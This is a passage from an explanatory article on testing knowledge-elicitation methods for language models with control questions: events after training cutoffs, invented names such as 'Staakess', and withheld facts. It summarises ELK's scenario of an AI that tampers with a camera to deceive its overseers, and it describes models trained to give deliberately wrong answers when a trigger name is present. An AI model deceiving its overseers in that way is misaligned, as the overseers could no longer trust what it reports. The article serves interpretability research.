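# Known-unknown controls: testing knowledge elicitation on later events, invented names and withheld facts

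## What an elicitation method claims, and why it needs facts the model cannot know

A known-unknown control is a question whose answer a language model cannot know. Researchers use such questions to test methods for finding out what a model knows, because if a method reports knowledge of the answer, the method must be wrong. One example is the sentence "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Neither place exists. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, generated the names and more than 6,000 statements of this kind to test procedures that read from a model's internal computation whether a statement is true. The usual tool is a binary probe, which adds up the numbers inside the model, each multiplied by a learned weight, and outputs "true" or "false" depending on which side of a threshold the total falls. The probe must therefore label the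 Staakess sentence true or false, and if the total is far from the threshold, a reader will take the label as confident.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad added a statistical wrapper that lets binary probes return "neither" whenever the score does not single out one label. In tests on 16 open models, the probes still frequently and confidently labeled statements about invented things "true" or "false". The probes' results on real cities would not have revealed this problem.

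### What a model stores, and how researchers read it

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text using a very large set of numbers, its weights, which start out random. During training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and gradually adjusts the weights to make the words that actually came next more probable. If the text contains Einstein's birth year many times, the weights end up giving "1879" a high probability after "Einstein was born in the year". The weights contain no entry for Einstein that anyone could look up. In *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025) write each such fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object (Einstein, birth year, 1879) and describe the facts as latently embedded in the model's parameters. Estimating how many of these facts a model holds is itself a research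 problem.

The training text also ends somewhere. The training cutoff is the date after which, according to the developer, the training data contains nothing. The model can have no record of later events unless somebody supplies them, in the prompt or through a search tool. (The stated date is only a rough guide: measured knowledge may drop off earlier or later, at what researchers call the effective cutoff.)

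An elicitation method is any procedure that reports what a model knows. The methods fall into three families, and the most obvious is to ask the model. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a page by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, calls some variation on "ask the model what it thinks" the most common approach. A researcher can read the model's answer, or offer several answers and compare the probabilities the model assigns to them. The result depends on the wording of the prompt. Wu and colleagues gave Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, the words "Peter Grünberg was born in", and the model continued with "Munich in 1939". When they gave it only Einstein's name and birth year, followed by Grünberg's name, it produced 2007. When they put the birth years of four Nobel laureates before Grünberg's name, it produced 1939 again.

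Probes do not use the model's answers. Researchers run the model on many statements they know to be true or false, record its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), and fit a simple classifier that separates the true statements from the false ones. They can then apply the classifier to new statements. A verbalizer is a second language model that takes in the first model's activations and turns them into sentences, so it can respond to open questions, while a probe has only a fixed set of labels. But the verbalizer's own weights also store facts, so a fluent description of a person may come from the activations, from the verbalizer's training, or from neither.

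### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, is the classic statement of why we cannot simply trust a model's answers. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions, and the system carries out the actions whose forecast footage looks good to its human overseers. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the footage shows the diamond safely on its pedestal whatever has happened to it. To forecast this footage correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere in its computation, but the overseers cannot see the tampering in the footage. To ask about it, they train an added component, the reporter, to answer questions from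 the predictor's internal state. They can train the reporter only on cases simple enough for humans to check.

Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would do equally well in that training. The direct translator converts what the predictor has represented into human terms. The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the footage. The two give the same answers in every case that humans can check, so the training data cannot favour either. They differ only when the footage is misleading. Elicitation has the same problem in general, because the researcher wants a method that reports the model's knowledge independently of its answer but cannot directly check the report in the cases that matter.

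A human simulator would also give an answer when the predictor knew nothing, as long as a human viewer would have formed an opinion. Probes run a similar risk because their training labels come from people. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo". Anyone with a map can label it false, but the model may have no information about Bissau. A probe that learns to output "false" here may therefore have learned the human labels instead of anything in the model.

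The best-known testbed for the problem covers the case where a model knows the correct answer but gives a different one. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) trained 96 models, from eight base models and twelve datasets, to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" was in the prompt and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". In the addition dataset, for example, Bob's rule accepts a sum if it equals the true sum with its first digit raised by one. The paper fitted probes on Alice's prompts alone, applied them to Bob's, and measured how well their scores separated true statements from false ones using AUROC (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The best probe recovered 89% of the AUROC gap between the truthful and untruthful settings, and 75% on questions harder than those it was fitted on.

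That is good evidence that a probe can find knowledge that the model's output contradicts. But it doesn't give a rate of false reports, because Mallen and colleagues assume from the start that the model is knowledgeable. This assumption matters for interpreting their results on hard questions about authorship, where even a probe fitted on correct labels in Alice's prompts reached an AUROC of only 0.64, the same as the floor it was supposed to beat. We can't tell from this design whether the models held few of those facts or held them but a linear probe could not find them.

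### Four states behind one confident answer

Llama2-7B's answer about Grünberg gives the right year but the wrong town (he came from Pilsen), and it states both with equal confidence. Four states of the model's knowledge could produce an answer like this.

A model may hold a fact in its weights and output it. It may also hold a fact and not output it, either because training has taught it to answer otherwise, as with Bob, or because ordinary text generation never produces it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) looked for facts that generation misses in three open models, using about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The study sampled 1,000 answers to each question and compared a classifier fitted on the model's internal states with scores computed from its output probabilities. The classifier found more knowledge in all three models,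 by 40% on average in relative terms, with gaps ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

Their measure also gives a meaning to the third state, weakly known. For each question, it is the share of all pairs of a correct answer and a plausible wrong one in which the score ranks the correct answer higher. A share of 1 counts as perfect knowledge. At 0.8, say, the weights favour the correct answer but not consistently, and the model will give it under some wordings and miss it under others. When the weights hold nothing that bears on the fact, the score ranks the pairs by chance, and over many questions the share should average about a half, unless the form of the answers hints at which is correct.

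A model can answer correctly because it knows the fact, half knows it, or guesses without ever having seen it. A wrong answer is also ambiguous, since the model may still know the right one.

A fact the model lacks can even look like deeply hidden knowledge. In 56% of the questions of Gekhman and colleagues, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. They then added the true answer to the candidates by hand, and in 9% of the questions the classifier scored it above every wrong candidate. They interpret this as perfect knowledge that the model almost never outputs, and they may well be right. But a scorer with no information would also put the right answer first in about one of every *n* questions with *n* candidates, and 1,000 samples may contain far fewer than 1,000 different answers. The classifier might also prefer the added answer simply because it names a real person or company, whereas some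 of the sampled answers may not. Running the same procedure on questions whose answers the model cannot know, and counting how often the true answer comes first, would show how much of the 9% arises in these ways.

### Why familiar facts are no test

Suppose two probes each label 95 of 100 familiar statements correctly. On statements about places the model has never encountered, one probe's scores fall near its threshold, while the other's are as extreme as before. Testing on more familiar statements would not reveal this difference, because the model has relevant knowledge about all of them and a definite verdict is always appropriate. Familiar facts also make a method look better than it is if its answers come from somewhere other than the model under study, as with a verbalizer trained on the same encyclopedia.

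The target items, the ones of real interest, do not help either, because it is an open question whether the model knows their answers. A researcher who could settle that question independently would not need the method.

Laboratory scientists handle the same difficulty with a negative control, a sample that lacks the substance being tested for but goes through the identical procedure. Anything the test detects in that sample is an error. The counterpart in knowledge elicitation is the control item, a question whose answer, or a statement whose truth, the model cannot know. A method's false-knowledge rate is the share of control items on which it reports knowledge. A method that always reported ignorance would have a false-knowledge rate of zero but be useless, so researchers also include positive controls, items the model is known to know, to check that the method can find knowledge.

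### Foils and random labels

Psychologists were using the idea on people long before. Paulhus and Bruce designed the over-claiming technique in 1990, according to the University of British Columbia's page *The Over-Claiming Technique (OCT)*. Participants rate how familiar they are with persons, events and things, from 1 ("never heard of it") to 5 ("completely familiar"), and some of the items do not exist. Any rating above 1 for one of these foils suggests that the participant is claiming knowledge he or she does not have. The answers yield two scores, which the Paulhus Lab describes as accuracy, the ability to tell real items from foils, and bias, the overall tendency to claim familiarity. Without the foils, somebody who circled 5 throughout would look very well informed. Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, used the method to measure self-enhancement independently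 of ability. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, trace their experiments on language models to that paper and to later work by Atir and colleagues (2015). The 2026 experiments set real products beside fabricated twins, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk. People overclaim partly out of vanity, which cannot explain a probe's errors, but the design of the test carries over to probes.

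Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a different control to study probes of ELMo, an earlier language model. A probe can predict a word's part of speech from ELMo's activations with about 97% accuracy, but this doesn't show whether ELMo encodes grammar or the probe learned the task from its training examples. To distinguish these possibilities, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and trained the same probes on these tags, which a probe can get right only by memorising them word by word. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on the real tags and 92.8% on the random ones, while a linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The difference between the two accuracies, which they call selectivity, was 4.5 points for the hidden-layer probe and 26.0 for the linear probe, although the two did almost equally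 well on the real tags. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents control tasks and selectivity in this form.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) accept that probes need controlled baselines but dispute this one. They argue that giving each word a fixed random tag makes a rather trivial task, since the best possible solver is a lookup table, and that selectivity then penalises a probe for memorising words, which is part of knowing a language. To estimate how much information the activations carry, they would use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest estimate. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem, which is that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when a model with random weights replaced the trained one.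 The control score therefore depends on the model's activations as well as on the probe, contrary to what Hewitt and Liang had assumed.

The objection of Pimentel and colleagues is weaker when the target is a fact about the world. A probe can learn from examples which words are nouns, but even a powerful probe cannot learn whom a particular person married from examples of other couples. Gekhman and colleagues therefore require that the classifier not be trained on the fact under test. A powerful probe can still learn features of wording or names that tend to go with true statements. Random labels do not measure this effect, nor do they show what a probe outputs when the model has no knowledge to find.

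### Three ways to make sure that a model is ignorant

Researchers have three main ways of obtaining control items, and each has its own weak points.

| Control item | What makes the model ignorant | How that can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training cutoff | It had not happened when the developer gathered the training data | The data runs later than the stated date, or a search tool or the prompt supplies the news; the event was predictable |
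| Invented entity | No text describes it, because the researchers made it up | The name turns out to belong to something real, or the test set gets into later training data; the name hints at an answer |
| Withheld fact | The researchers keep it out of one model's training, usually while they teach it to another copy | Other training documents mention or imply it; the model can work it out from related facts |

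The claim that a model cannot know a fact has two parts. The first is that the fact never reached the model through training data, tools or the prompt. If it did, the control is contaminated. The second is that the model cannot infer the answer from the information it does have. An election held after the cutoff may have had an obvious favourite, and the prompt itself may narrow the possible answers. Wu and colleagues note that the wording "x is elected y" rules out posts such as professor and favours posts such as president. How much a lucky guess matters depends on the kind of item. Staakess is an invented place, so any definite answer about its location is wrong. But a football final played after the cutoff did have a winner, and a model that names one of the two teams at random will be right half the time.

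Besides the facts a model cannot know, there are many it could have learned but did not. These appear in the training data, perhaps only once, and leave no usable trace in the weights. In practice, an elicitation method is most likely to mislead about these facts, but nobody can list them in advance, so control items stand in for them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad call their invented cities and drugs proxies that need further validation, and suggest facts from after the training period as a more natural source of examples. With invented names, a method might respond to the strangeness of a name like Staakess and still report confident knowledge of a real village that appeared once in the training data.

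## Events after the training cutoff: finding the cutoff and choosing the questions

Events from after a model's training data ends make control items that look like ordinary facts. They involve real people and places, so a method cannot do well on them just by reacting to strange names. Choosing them requires knowing when the training data ends, but the developer's stated date, the model's own answer and the measured date can differ by a year or more.

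To build such a set, researchers first establish when the model's knowledge ends, leave a margin after that date, and collect events from after the margin. They then write questions about those events, verify the answers, and set an expiry date for the set, since later models will have been trained on text about the same events.

### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, looked for the date at which models start to fail questions about the news. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and grouped each day's items by topic. On average, ten outlets had reported each story they selected. The open model DeepSeek-V3 drafted 8,415 candidate questions from the articles. The team then checked the candidates by hand and kept 1,713, about seven per week.

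Every model gets all 1,713 questions, with an instruction not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it doesn't know. DeepSeek-V3 compares each answer with the reference answer and gives it 0, 1 or 2 points. To check this grading, two people scored 500 questions. Their agreement with DeepSeek-V3 was 0.81 and 0.83 by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Sorted by the date of the event, the scores make a long and noisy series, and the team needed a rule for deciding where it drops. They used a standard algorithm called PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), which cuts the series into segments so as to make this total as small as possible:

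total = (sum of the costs of all segments) + β × (number of cuts)

The cost of a segment measures how widely its scores scatter around their average, usually as a sum of squared differences. Every extra cut reduces the scatter, so the penalty β keeps the algorithm from cutting everywhere. With squared differences, a cut between n₁ scores averaging m₁ and n₂ scores averaging m₂ reduces the scatter by n₁n₂/(n₁+n₂) × (m₁ − m₂)². The algorithm therefore finds a cutoff easily when the drop is deep and there are many questions on both sides of it. It finds no cut for the small model Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, which averaged 0.04 points over the whole period, because the model's scores were already too low to fall much.

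xAI's Grok-4 gave the cleanest result. Its average stays near 1.7 points from the beginning of 2021 until late 2024, when the algorithm finds two cuts, on 18 November 2024 and 1 January 2025. Across those cuts, the share of questions Grok-4 refuses to answer rises from 6.5% to 77.0%.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 has two cuts, in February 2023 and December 2024. Its average falls from 1.25 to 0.93 and then to 0.05, while its refusals rise from 28.7% to 46.8% and then to 95.1%. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, has one cut, in September 2023. Its average falls from 0.72 to 0.19, but it refuses only 32.2% of the questions after the cut, so it answers most questions about events it seems to have little information about.

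### Refusals that look like ignorance

These averages don't distinguish a model that lacks a fact from one that declines to give it. Developers train many chat models to decline questions about events after a declared cutoff, and a model can decline even if its training data covered the event. Pęzik and colleagues track refusals separately for this reason.

Their figures allow a rough check. A refusal should score 0 because it has nothing in common with the reference answer, so dividing a segment's average by the share of questions the model answered gives the average score of its attempted answers. For Claude Sonnet 4, this is 1.25/0.713, or 1.75, before February 2023, and 0.93/0.532, also 1.75, between February 2023 and December 2024. The first drop therefore came from the model answering less often. When it did answer, it was as accurate about the later events as about the earlier ones.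 The averages fit two explanations. The model may have known fewer of the later events and declined in the right places, or it may have learned to be cautious about recent events that it did know. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives 0.77 before the cut and 0.28 after it, a drop that is much harder to explain by caution.

A chat model that declines every question about recent events will have a very low false-knowledge rate when researchers simply ask it questions, whatever its weights contain. If the weights do hold the fact, a probe that reports knowledge is right, but the researcher will count its report as an error. Before using a chat model's refusals as evidence that its weights lack the facts, it's worth requiring an answer or putting the same questions to a version of the model without the chat training.

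Models that attempt an answer sometimes get it right by luck, too. *LLMLagBench* includes a Polish model built by further training Mistral Small 3.2. On 252 questions about events after its cutoff, the model earned full marks on 20, or 7.9%, which the team attributes to guessing and grading errors. The original Mistral model attempted only 15 questions about 2025 and got all of them wrong.

### Why some models show several cutoffs

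Many models, including Claude Sonnet 4, show more than one drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that these drops may correspond to stages of training. A developer first trains a model on a very large body of text (pretraining), may continue later on newer text, and finally trains it on example conversations and ratings of answers (post-training). The data for each stage has its own end date. A model's training data could thus cover 2022 thoroughly, 2024 with gaps, and last spring only where the example conversations mention it.

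That is plausible for any single model, but the dates in their results make me doubt it as a general explanation... 

At least eleven models from nine developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon, show their first drop on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine developers are unlikely to have ended a stage of training in the same fortnight. The questions may get harder at that point, or the developers may have used the same public web data, which becomes sparser around then.

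Results from an earlier method give some reason to suspect the web data. Cheng and colleagues (2024), whose work Pęzik and colleagues summarise, estimated effective cutoffs from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of N words or word pieces, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p), where p is the probability that the model gave to each piece that came next. A researcher can compare perplexity on text from different dates to find the date whose text the model predicts best, without asking the model questions that it might refuse to answer. Cheng and colleagues found that effective cutoffs often differ from the stated ones. They traced this to failures in removing duplicate documents and to old material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that developers use for training. Their method needs the model's probabilities, so it works only on open models.

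Control items should be events from after the last possible date of any training data, not just from after the model's first drop. Events from before the first drop are good positive controls. Events between the two dates are target items, because the model may have learned about one event but not the next. For Claude Sonnet 4, the two dates are nearly two years apart.

### Detected, declared and self-reported dates

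The table compares three dates for some of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested. The declared dates are the ones they collected.

| Model | Drops in measured scores | Declared cutoff | Cutoff the model gave when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | Nov 2024, Jan 2025 | Nov 2024 | Oct or Nov 2023 (the paper gives both) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Feb 2023, Dec 2024 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Sep 2023 | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 |
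| GPT-4o (Aug 2024 version) | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mar 2024, Jun 2024 | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 |
| Kimi K2 | Feb 2023, Jan 2025 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (version 0125) | Sep 2021, Apr 2022 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2021 |

The models' own answers are the least useful for finding the cutoff. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, almost three years before its declared cutoff. That is the declared cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the answer may come from text about that older model.

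Declared cutoff dates need checking in the developer's own documents, because second-hand lists mix accurate and inaccurate dates. The July 2025 date for Kimi K2 comes from a third-party website, not from its developer, Moonshot AI. AI21 has given the cutoff of its Jamba Large 1.7 as both March and August 2024 in different places. Some developers publish no date. For those models, *ORQA* (Krishnan, Chang and Nagaraj, 2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, inferred cutoffs from release dates, which amounts to guessing how long the developer took to finish the model.

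Most of the last drops come before the declared date or in the same month. Later drops are the problem for control items, because the model may know events from after its declared cutoff. The last drop comes one month after the declared month for Grok-3, two months after for Grok-4 and seven months after for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A margin of a few weeks would have let contaminated items through for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

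### How later facts get in

Post-training is one way a model can learn about events after its pretraining cutoff. People write and rate the example conversations after pretraining has ended, and those examples can mention recent events. A few such mentions would hardly change the average score on a news benchmark, but they could contaminate a particular question.

Companies also change the models they serve over the internet, and they need not announce it, so the same name may refer to different weights a few months later. Pęzik and colleagues therefore treat the release date as a hard upper bound on the training data only for models whose weights anyone can download. For these models, the safest choice is to use only events from after the day the developer published the weights, which avoids guessing at a margin. For other models, a researcher should name a dated version, if one is available,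 and run the whole test on it within a short period.

Search tools can supply the answer. When Krishnan and colleagues gave the best models a web search tool, their scores on multiple-choice questions rose from about 59–62% to 78–80%. Some services may search without being told to, so researchers have to confirm that search is off.

The prompt can also reveal information about later events. Many services put a system prompt, a block of instructions hidden from the user, before the conversation, and it may contain the current date or recent facts. From the date alone, a model can infer that an election is over, though not who won, and can narrow its answers to any question that begins with "when". The question itself can reveal more. "On what date did George Foreman die?" presupposes that Foreman is dead, so it can test only whether the model knows the date.

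### Choosing events and writing the questions

An item's date must be the date of the fact, which can be much earlier than the date of the document that reports it. *ORQA* used document dates in its contamination check. Its 480 questions come from documents by regulators, licensing boards and professional associations. Krishnan and colleagues estimated publication dates for 219 of them, mostly from web addresses or from a typical date for the website, and compared each model's accuracy on documents from before and after its cutoff. They reasoned that a model cannot have memorised a document published after its training, so scores should be lower on the later documents if memorisation was inflating the results. Fourteen of fifteen models did as well or better on the later documents. They took this as evidence against contamination, but a later document can report facts that were already public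 before the cutoff.

It is at least as likely that the later documents repeat older rules. One *ORQA* question asks for the exposure limit for certain anaesthetic gases, and a guideline reissued in 2025 can state the same limit as one from decades earlier. The model can know the answer without having seen the later document. With the questions split by these dates, GPT-5.4 answered 77.8% of the "later" ones correctly and 59.3% of the earlier ones. A model with no relevant knowledge would be right about one time in six. These questions would therefore be useless as control items, though they may still measure professional knowledge.

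News articles also contain old facts, and Pęzik and colleagues had to remove many of them by hand. For example, the drafting model used an article from April 2022 to write a question about which horse had won the Grand National in 2021. The team also rejected questions about scheduled events, such as the date of Rosh Hashanah in 2022, and events announced in advance, such as the state funeral of Queen Elizabeth II. They accepted a question about the date Disney announced Bob Iger's return as chief executive. They also accepted one about what Sir Arthur Conan Doyle was doing according to the 1921 United Kingdom census. The census entry, which suggested he was holding a séance, was a century old but had only just become news.

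Even careful selection leaves questions that a model can get right by luck, such as an *LLMLagBench* question about which of two named players won a tennis semi-final. Other later events can be predicted by ordinary forecasting, so a correct answer to either kind of question may be a guess.

Question writers have to verify the date of each event as well as the answer. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tells a model to assume that today is some past date and then asks about a later event. One example in the paper sets the date to 28 January 2012 and asks when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground off Italy. The ship ran aground on 13 January, so a correct answer would reveal nothing from after the set date. If the same error is also in the data, the benchmark will count a legitimate answer as a leak.

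The grading needs checking too. A model asked about Foreman could answer that he was still alive as of 2025. Pęzik and colleagues warn that the grading model may accept this answer because it sounds reasonable for a model whose training data ends earlier. In a control set, that error would make the model look as if it knew about the event.

### Asking the model whether it knows the event

A simpler method is to ask the model whether it has heard of an event. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) did this in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, for an experiment that needed claims the model could not check from memory. They started with 20 topics that they regarded as developments after October 2023, the training cutoff of GPT-4o-mini. For each topic, they asked the model in what year the event had occurred, whether it had reliable knowledge of it, which specific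 facts it could recall, and how confident it was from 1 to 5. The model reported knowing 12 of the topics, with a confidence of 4, and the researchers excluded them. For the other eight, it reported no reliable knowledge, no specific facts and a confidence of 1.

Those eight included the 2024 Paris Olympics. The International Olympic Committee had awarded the Games to Paris in 2017, and the model's training data, which ran to October 2023, certainly covered the preparations. Another was Project 2025, a plan for a conservative US administration. The study's "post-cutoff" true claims about it include that the Heritage Foundation set it up in 2022 and that a forerunner was published in 1981. A third topic, "Murder, Homicide, and Violent-Crime Cases", isn't an event. The model was probably reacting to a year or a vague label rather than reporting what it had stored.

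In the second stage, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write 800 false claims about the eight topics, then asked GPT-4o-mini for a verdict on each claim and the basis for that verdict. It reported no basis for 398 claims and general knowledge for 370. They also ran this step with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the 240 claims used in the main experiment. That model's cutoff is January 2025, after the 2024 events in the set, but it reported no basis for 105 claims, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's 108. Guo and colleagues sensibly explain that nobody had published the invented claims, so a model can lack a basis for them even if it knows the event well. A report of "no basis" is therefore not evidence that the model is ignorant of the event.

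They acknowledge that both stages rely on the model's own reports, and these reports do contain some information. Without any help, GPT-4o-mini rated true claims only 0.28 points above the false ones for which it reported no basis, on a scale from 1 to 7, and 1.27 points above those for which it reported general knowledge. That may be enough for their purpose, but the approach is circular in a test of elicitation methods, because asking the model is itself one of the methods under test. The same version of GPT-4o-mini gave the *LLMLagBench* team October 2021 as the end of its training data, two years before the declared date.

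### Telling a model to forget

Another shortcut is to take an event the model does know and instruct it to answer as if the event had not yet happened. This would let people who backtest forecasting systems, or test them on past data, check a forecast without waiting a year. Liu and colleagues measured how well it works on four tasks, one of which uses about 300 events from 2007 to 2022 that two annotators judged unpredictable. They first asked each model for the exact date of each event, with no restriction, and kept only the events it could date. Then they set "today" to a week, a month or a year before the event and asked again. If the model still gave the exact date, they counted a leak.

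When the prompt set a date one week before the event and explicitly told the model not to use later information, GPT-4o leaked such information in 38.0% of cases, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 26.7% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 97.7%. With a date one year before the event, the rates were 3.5%, 1.9% and 71.7%. Asking the model to review its own answer for leaks worked better in most cases, but GPT-4o still leaked in 34.1% of cases at one week. On a different task, listing notable research papers up to a given date, the explicit instruction made GPT-4o and Claude leak more often. These models are old by now, and newer ones may follow such instructions better.

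Better obedience would not solve the problem, though. In the share price task, the models had to predict a price one year after the set date, and a prediction within 3% of the real price counted as a leak. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's leaks from 86.6% to 7.2%, but the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491. Somebody who did not know the prices would have stayed close to the analysts, so GPT-4o seems to have avoided the prices it knew instead of forecasting as if it didn't know them.

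An instruction is a problematic control because it changes the model's outputs but not its weights, so a probe or verbalizer that reports knowledge of the event in such a test may well be correct.

### Few later events, and when a set expires

Researchers most want to test the newest models, which have the fewest events after their cutoffs. At seven accepted questions per week, the *LLMLagBench* procedure yields about 90 questions for the three months after a model's data ends. *ORQA* had three questions for GPT-5.4 and ran each one three times, so the model's score of 77.8% is seven correct answers out of nine attempts. The shortage can also make the cutoff harder to find. In the formula above, the gain from a cut depends on the number of scores on each side, so a drop near the end of the series may be too short to detect.

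Waiting produces more events, but by then a newer model has usually replaced the one under study. For a future version of their benchmark, Krishnan and colleagues plan a separate subset drawn only from documents later than the cutoff of the newest model tested. This approach would be sound if they used the dates of the facts rather than the documents.

Each question needs an event date and is valid only for models whose training data certainly ends before that date. When a company changes the weights behind a model name, the whole set stops being valid for that name. Publishing the questions also shortens the time they stay valid, because the answers may then enter the next round of training data as a list. Pęzik and colleagues keep their questions private and run the tests for developers who ask.

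### Models trained only on old text

A model trained only on text from before, say, 1930 would end the shortage of control items. Any event since then could supply one, historians have long settled the answers, and skipping the first several years after the cutoff would still leave plenty of events. Such a model would also suit historical simulation, where Liu and colleagues warn that a system meant to re-enact the Second World War may draw on knowledge from after 1945.

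A model trained only on old text would be especially useful for testing verbalizers. Suppose a verbalizer built from a modern model reads the old-text model's activations and describes the 1969 Moon landing. The description must have come from the verbalizer's own training or from the prompt, not from the activations. This error is hard to isolate when both models were trained on the same facts.

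The drawback is that someone has to train the model from scratch on text with reliable dates. Scans of old books contain modern prefaces and catalogue notes, and a reprint may have the date of the first edition. Post-training on modern conversations would add modern knowledge, so the developer has to leave it out or write period material. There is also much less old text than modern text, so the model will be weaker and its activations may differ from those of current systems. If a method passes on an old-text model, researchers know that it does not invent knowledge there, but they would still need some recent events to check that the result holds for the model they care about.

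## Invented people, places and terms: making them and keeping them unknown

Later events stop being unknown once new models are trained on data that covers them, and few events have happened since the newest models' training cutoffs. Invented names avoid both problems because a researcher can generate thousands of them for any model at any time. But an invented name may still belong to something real, or it may look so odd that a method can reject it from its appearance alone. Most checks that reduce the first risk increase the second.

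### From real names to invented ones

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, who invented Staakess and Marbate, started from lists of real names. They took cities and countries from GeoNames (a public geographical database), medicines and the diseases they treat from DrugBank, and English nouns from a dictionary service. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, restate the procedure and reuse the resulting sentences as cases on which a model should suspend judgement. They prefer invented names to obscure real ones because nobody outside the developer can check whether an obscure real place appears in the training data.

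The generator is a Markov chain, a random process in which each step depends only on the present state. Here the state is a short run of letters. The program cuts every real name into overlapping pieces, counts how often each piece follows each other piece, and turns the counts into probabilities:

P(j after i) = count(i → j) / Σₓ count(i → x)

A list of three cities, Bergen, Berlin and Erlangen, can be cut into overlapping three-letter pieces. The piece "ber" is followed once by "erg" and once by "erl", so each has a probability of 1/2. "Erl" is followed by "rli" in Berlin and by "rla" in Erlangen, again with a probability of 1/2 each. A name that starts with "Ber" therefore becomes Bergen half the time, Berlin a quarter of the time, and Berlangen, which isn't on the list, a quarter of the time.

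Longer pieces copy longer stretches of real names, and shorter pieces give stranger results. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad used three-letter pieces for everything except countries, where they used two-letter pieces, perhaps because the list of countries is so short. (Dies and colleagues mention only two-letter pieces.)

Because the chain often reproduces real names, the researchers had to check every output. For cities, they first looked for the name among the main and alternative names in GeoNames. They then searched Google for "city" and the name, and dropped the name if the results included a city whose name differed by one or two letters. Berlangen would probably fail this check, because there is a Berlanga in Spain.

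| Kind of name | Generated | Left after the database or software check | Left after the web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 500 | 310 | 219 |
| Countries | 250 | 238 | 138 |
| Drugs | 500 | 315 | 243 |
| Diseases | 200 | 181 | 131 |
| English nouns | 4,000 | 3,305 | no search |

More than half of the city names failed one check or the other. The remaining names fill the same sentence templates as the real names, such as "The city of [city] is (not) located in [country]", with invented cities and countries paired at random. About a quarter of the country names first get an addition such as "Republic of" or "West". The 219 cities yield 876 affirmative sentences and 876 negated ones, so each name appears in about eight sentences. Errors on sentences about the same city, such as Staakess, are not independent, so the number of names is a better guide to the size of the set than the number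 of sentences.

A probe with a label for "neither" also needs invented names in its training data, and these must differ from the names in the test, or the probe can score well by remembering them. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad guarantee only that no pair of names appears in both training and test data. Dies and colleagues, who use the same split, write that no entity appears in both. That cannot be true of the countries, because the random pairing links nearly all of them through shared cities. The claim is also worth checking for the cities before reusing the set, given how often each one appears.

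### Matching invented names to real ones

If invented names are spelled more oddly than real ones, a method that only detects odd spelling could pass the test. To rule this out, researchers need real and invented items that are as similar as possible apart from whether they exist.

Invented names should match real ones in three main ways. They should have the same number of words, the same capitalisation and similar endings. They should seem to belong to the same category, so an invented drug should sound like a drug. They should also have the same number of tokens, the pieces into which a model splits its text. A famous city's name is often a single token, while an invented name with as many letters may take three or four, and a probe can detect that difference regardless of what the model knows.

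The drug names show how checking invented names can make them less like the real ones. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad filtered both sets with SciSpaCy, a program that marks technical terms in biomedical text. They kept real drug names only if the program tagged them as chemicals, and invented names only if it did not tag them. The second rule is a sensible precaution against reinventing a real substance. But the program probably relies partly on how a name looks, so the rule removes the invented names that look most like drugs. A probe may then separate real drugs from invented ones using the same features the program used to tag them.

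The real items also tend to be fairly well known. Half of the 1,400 real cities are the most populous ones in the database, and the researchers dropped any drug or disease whose name was missing from a large word-frequency list. The data set therefore has few obscure real things to compare with the invented ones.

An easy way to check how well the invented names match the real ones is to train a classifier on spelling and length alone. If the classifier can tell the two groups apart, a probe's success on the same names is hard to interpret. Matching names on their probability under the tested model would be a mistake, because a model assigns higher probability to names that appeared in its training data, so the matching would remove some of the knowledge the test is supposed to detect. Matching on probability under a simple model of letter sequences avoids this problem.

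### A study with matched twins

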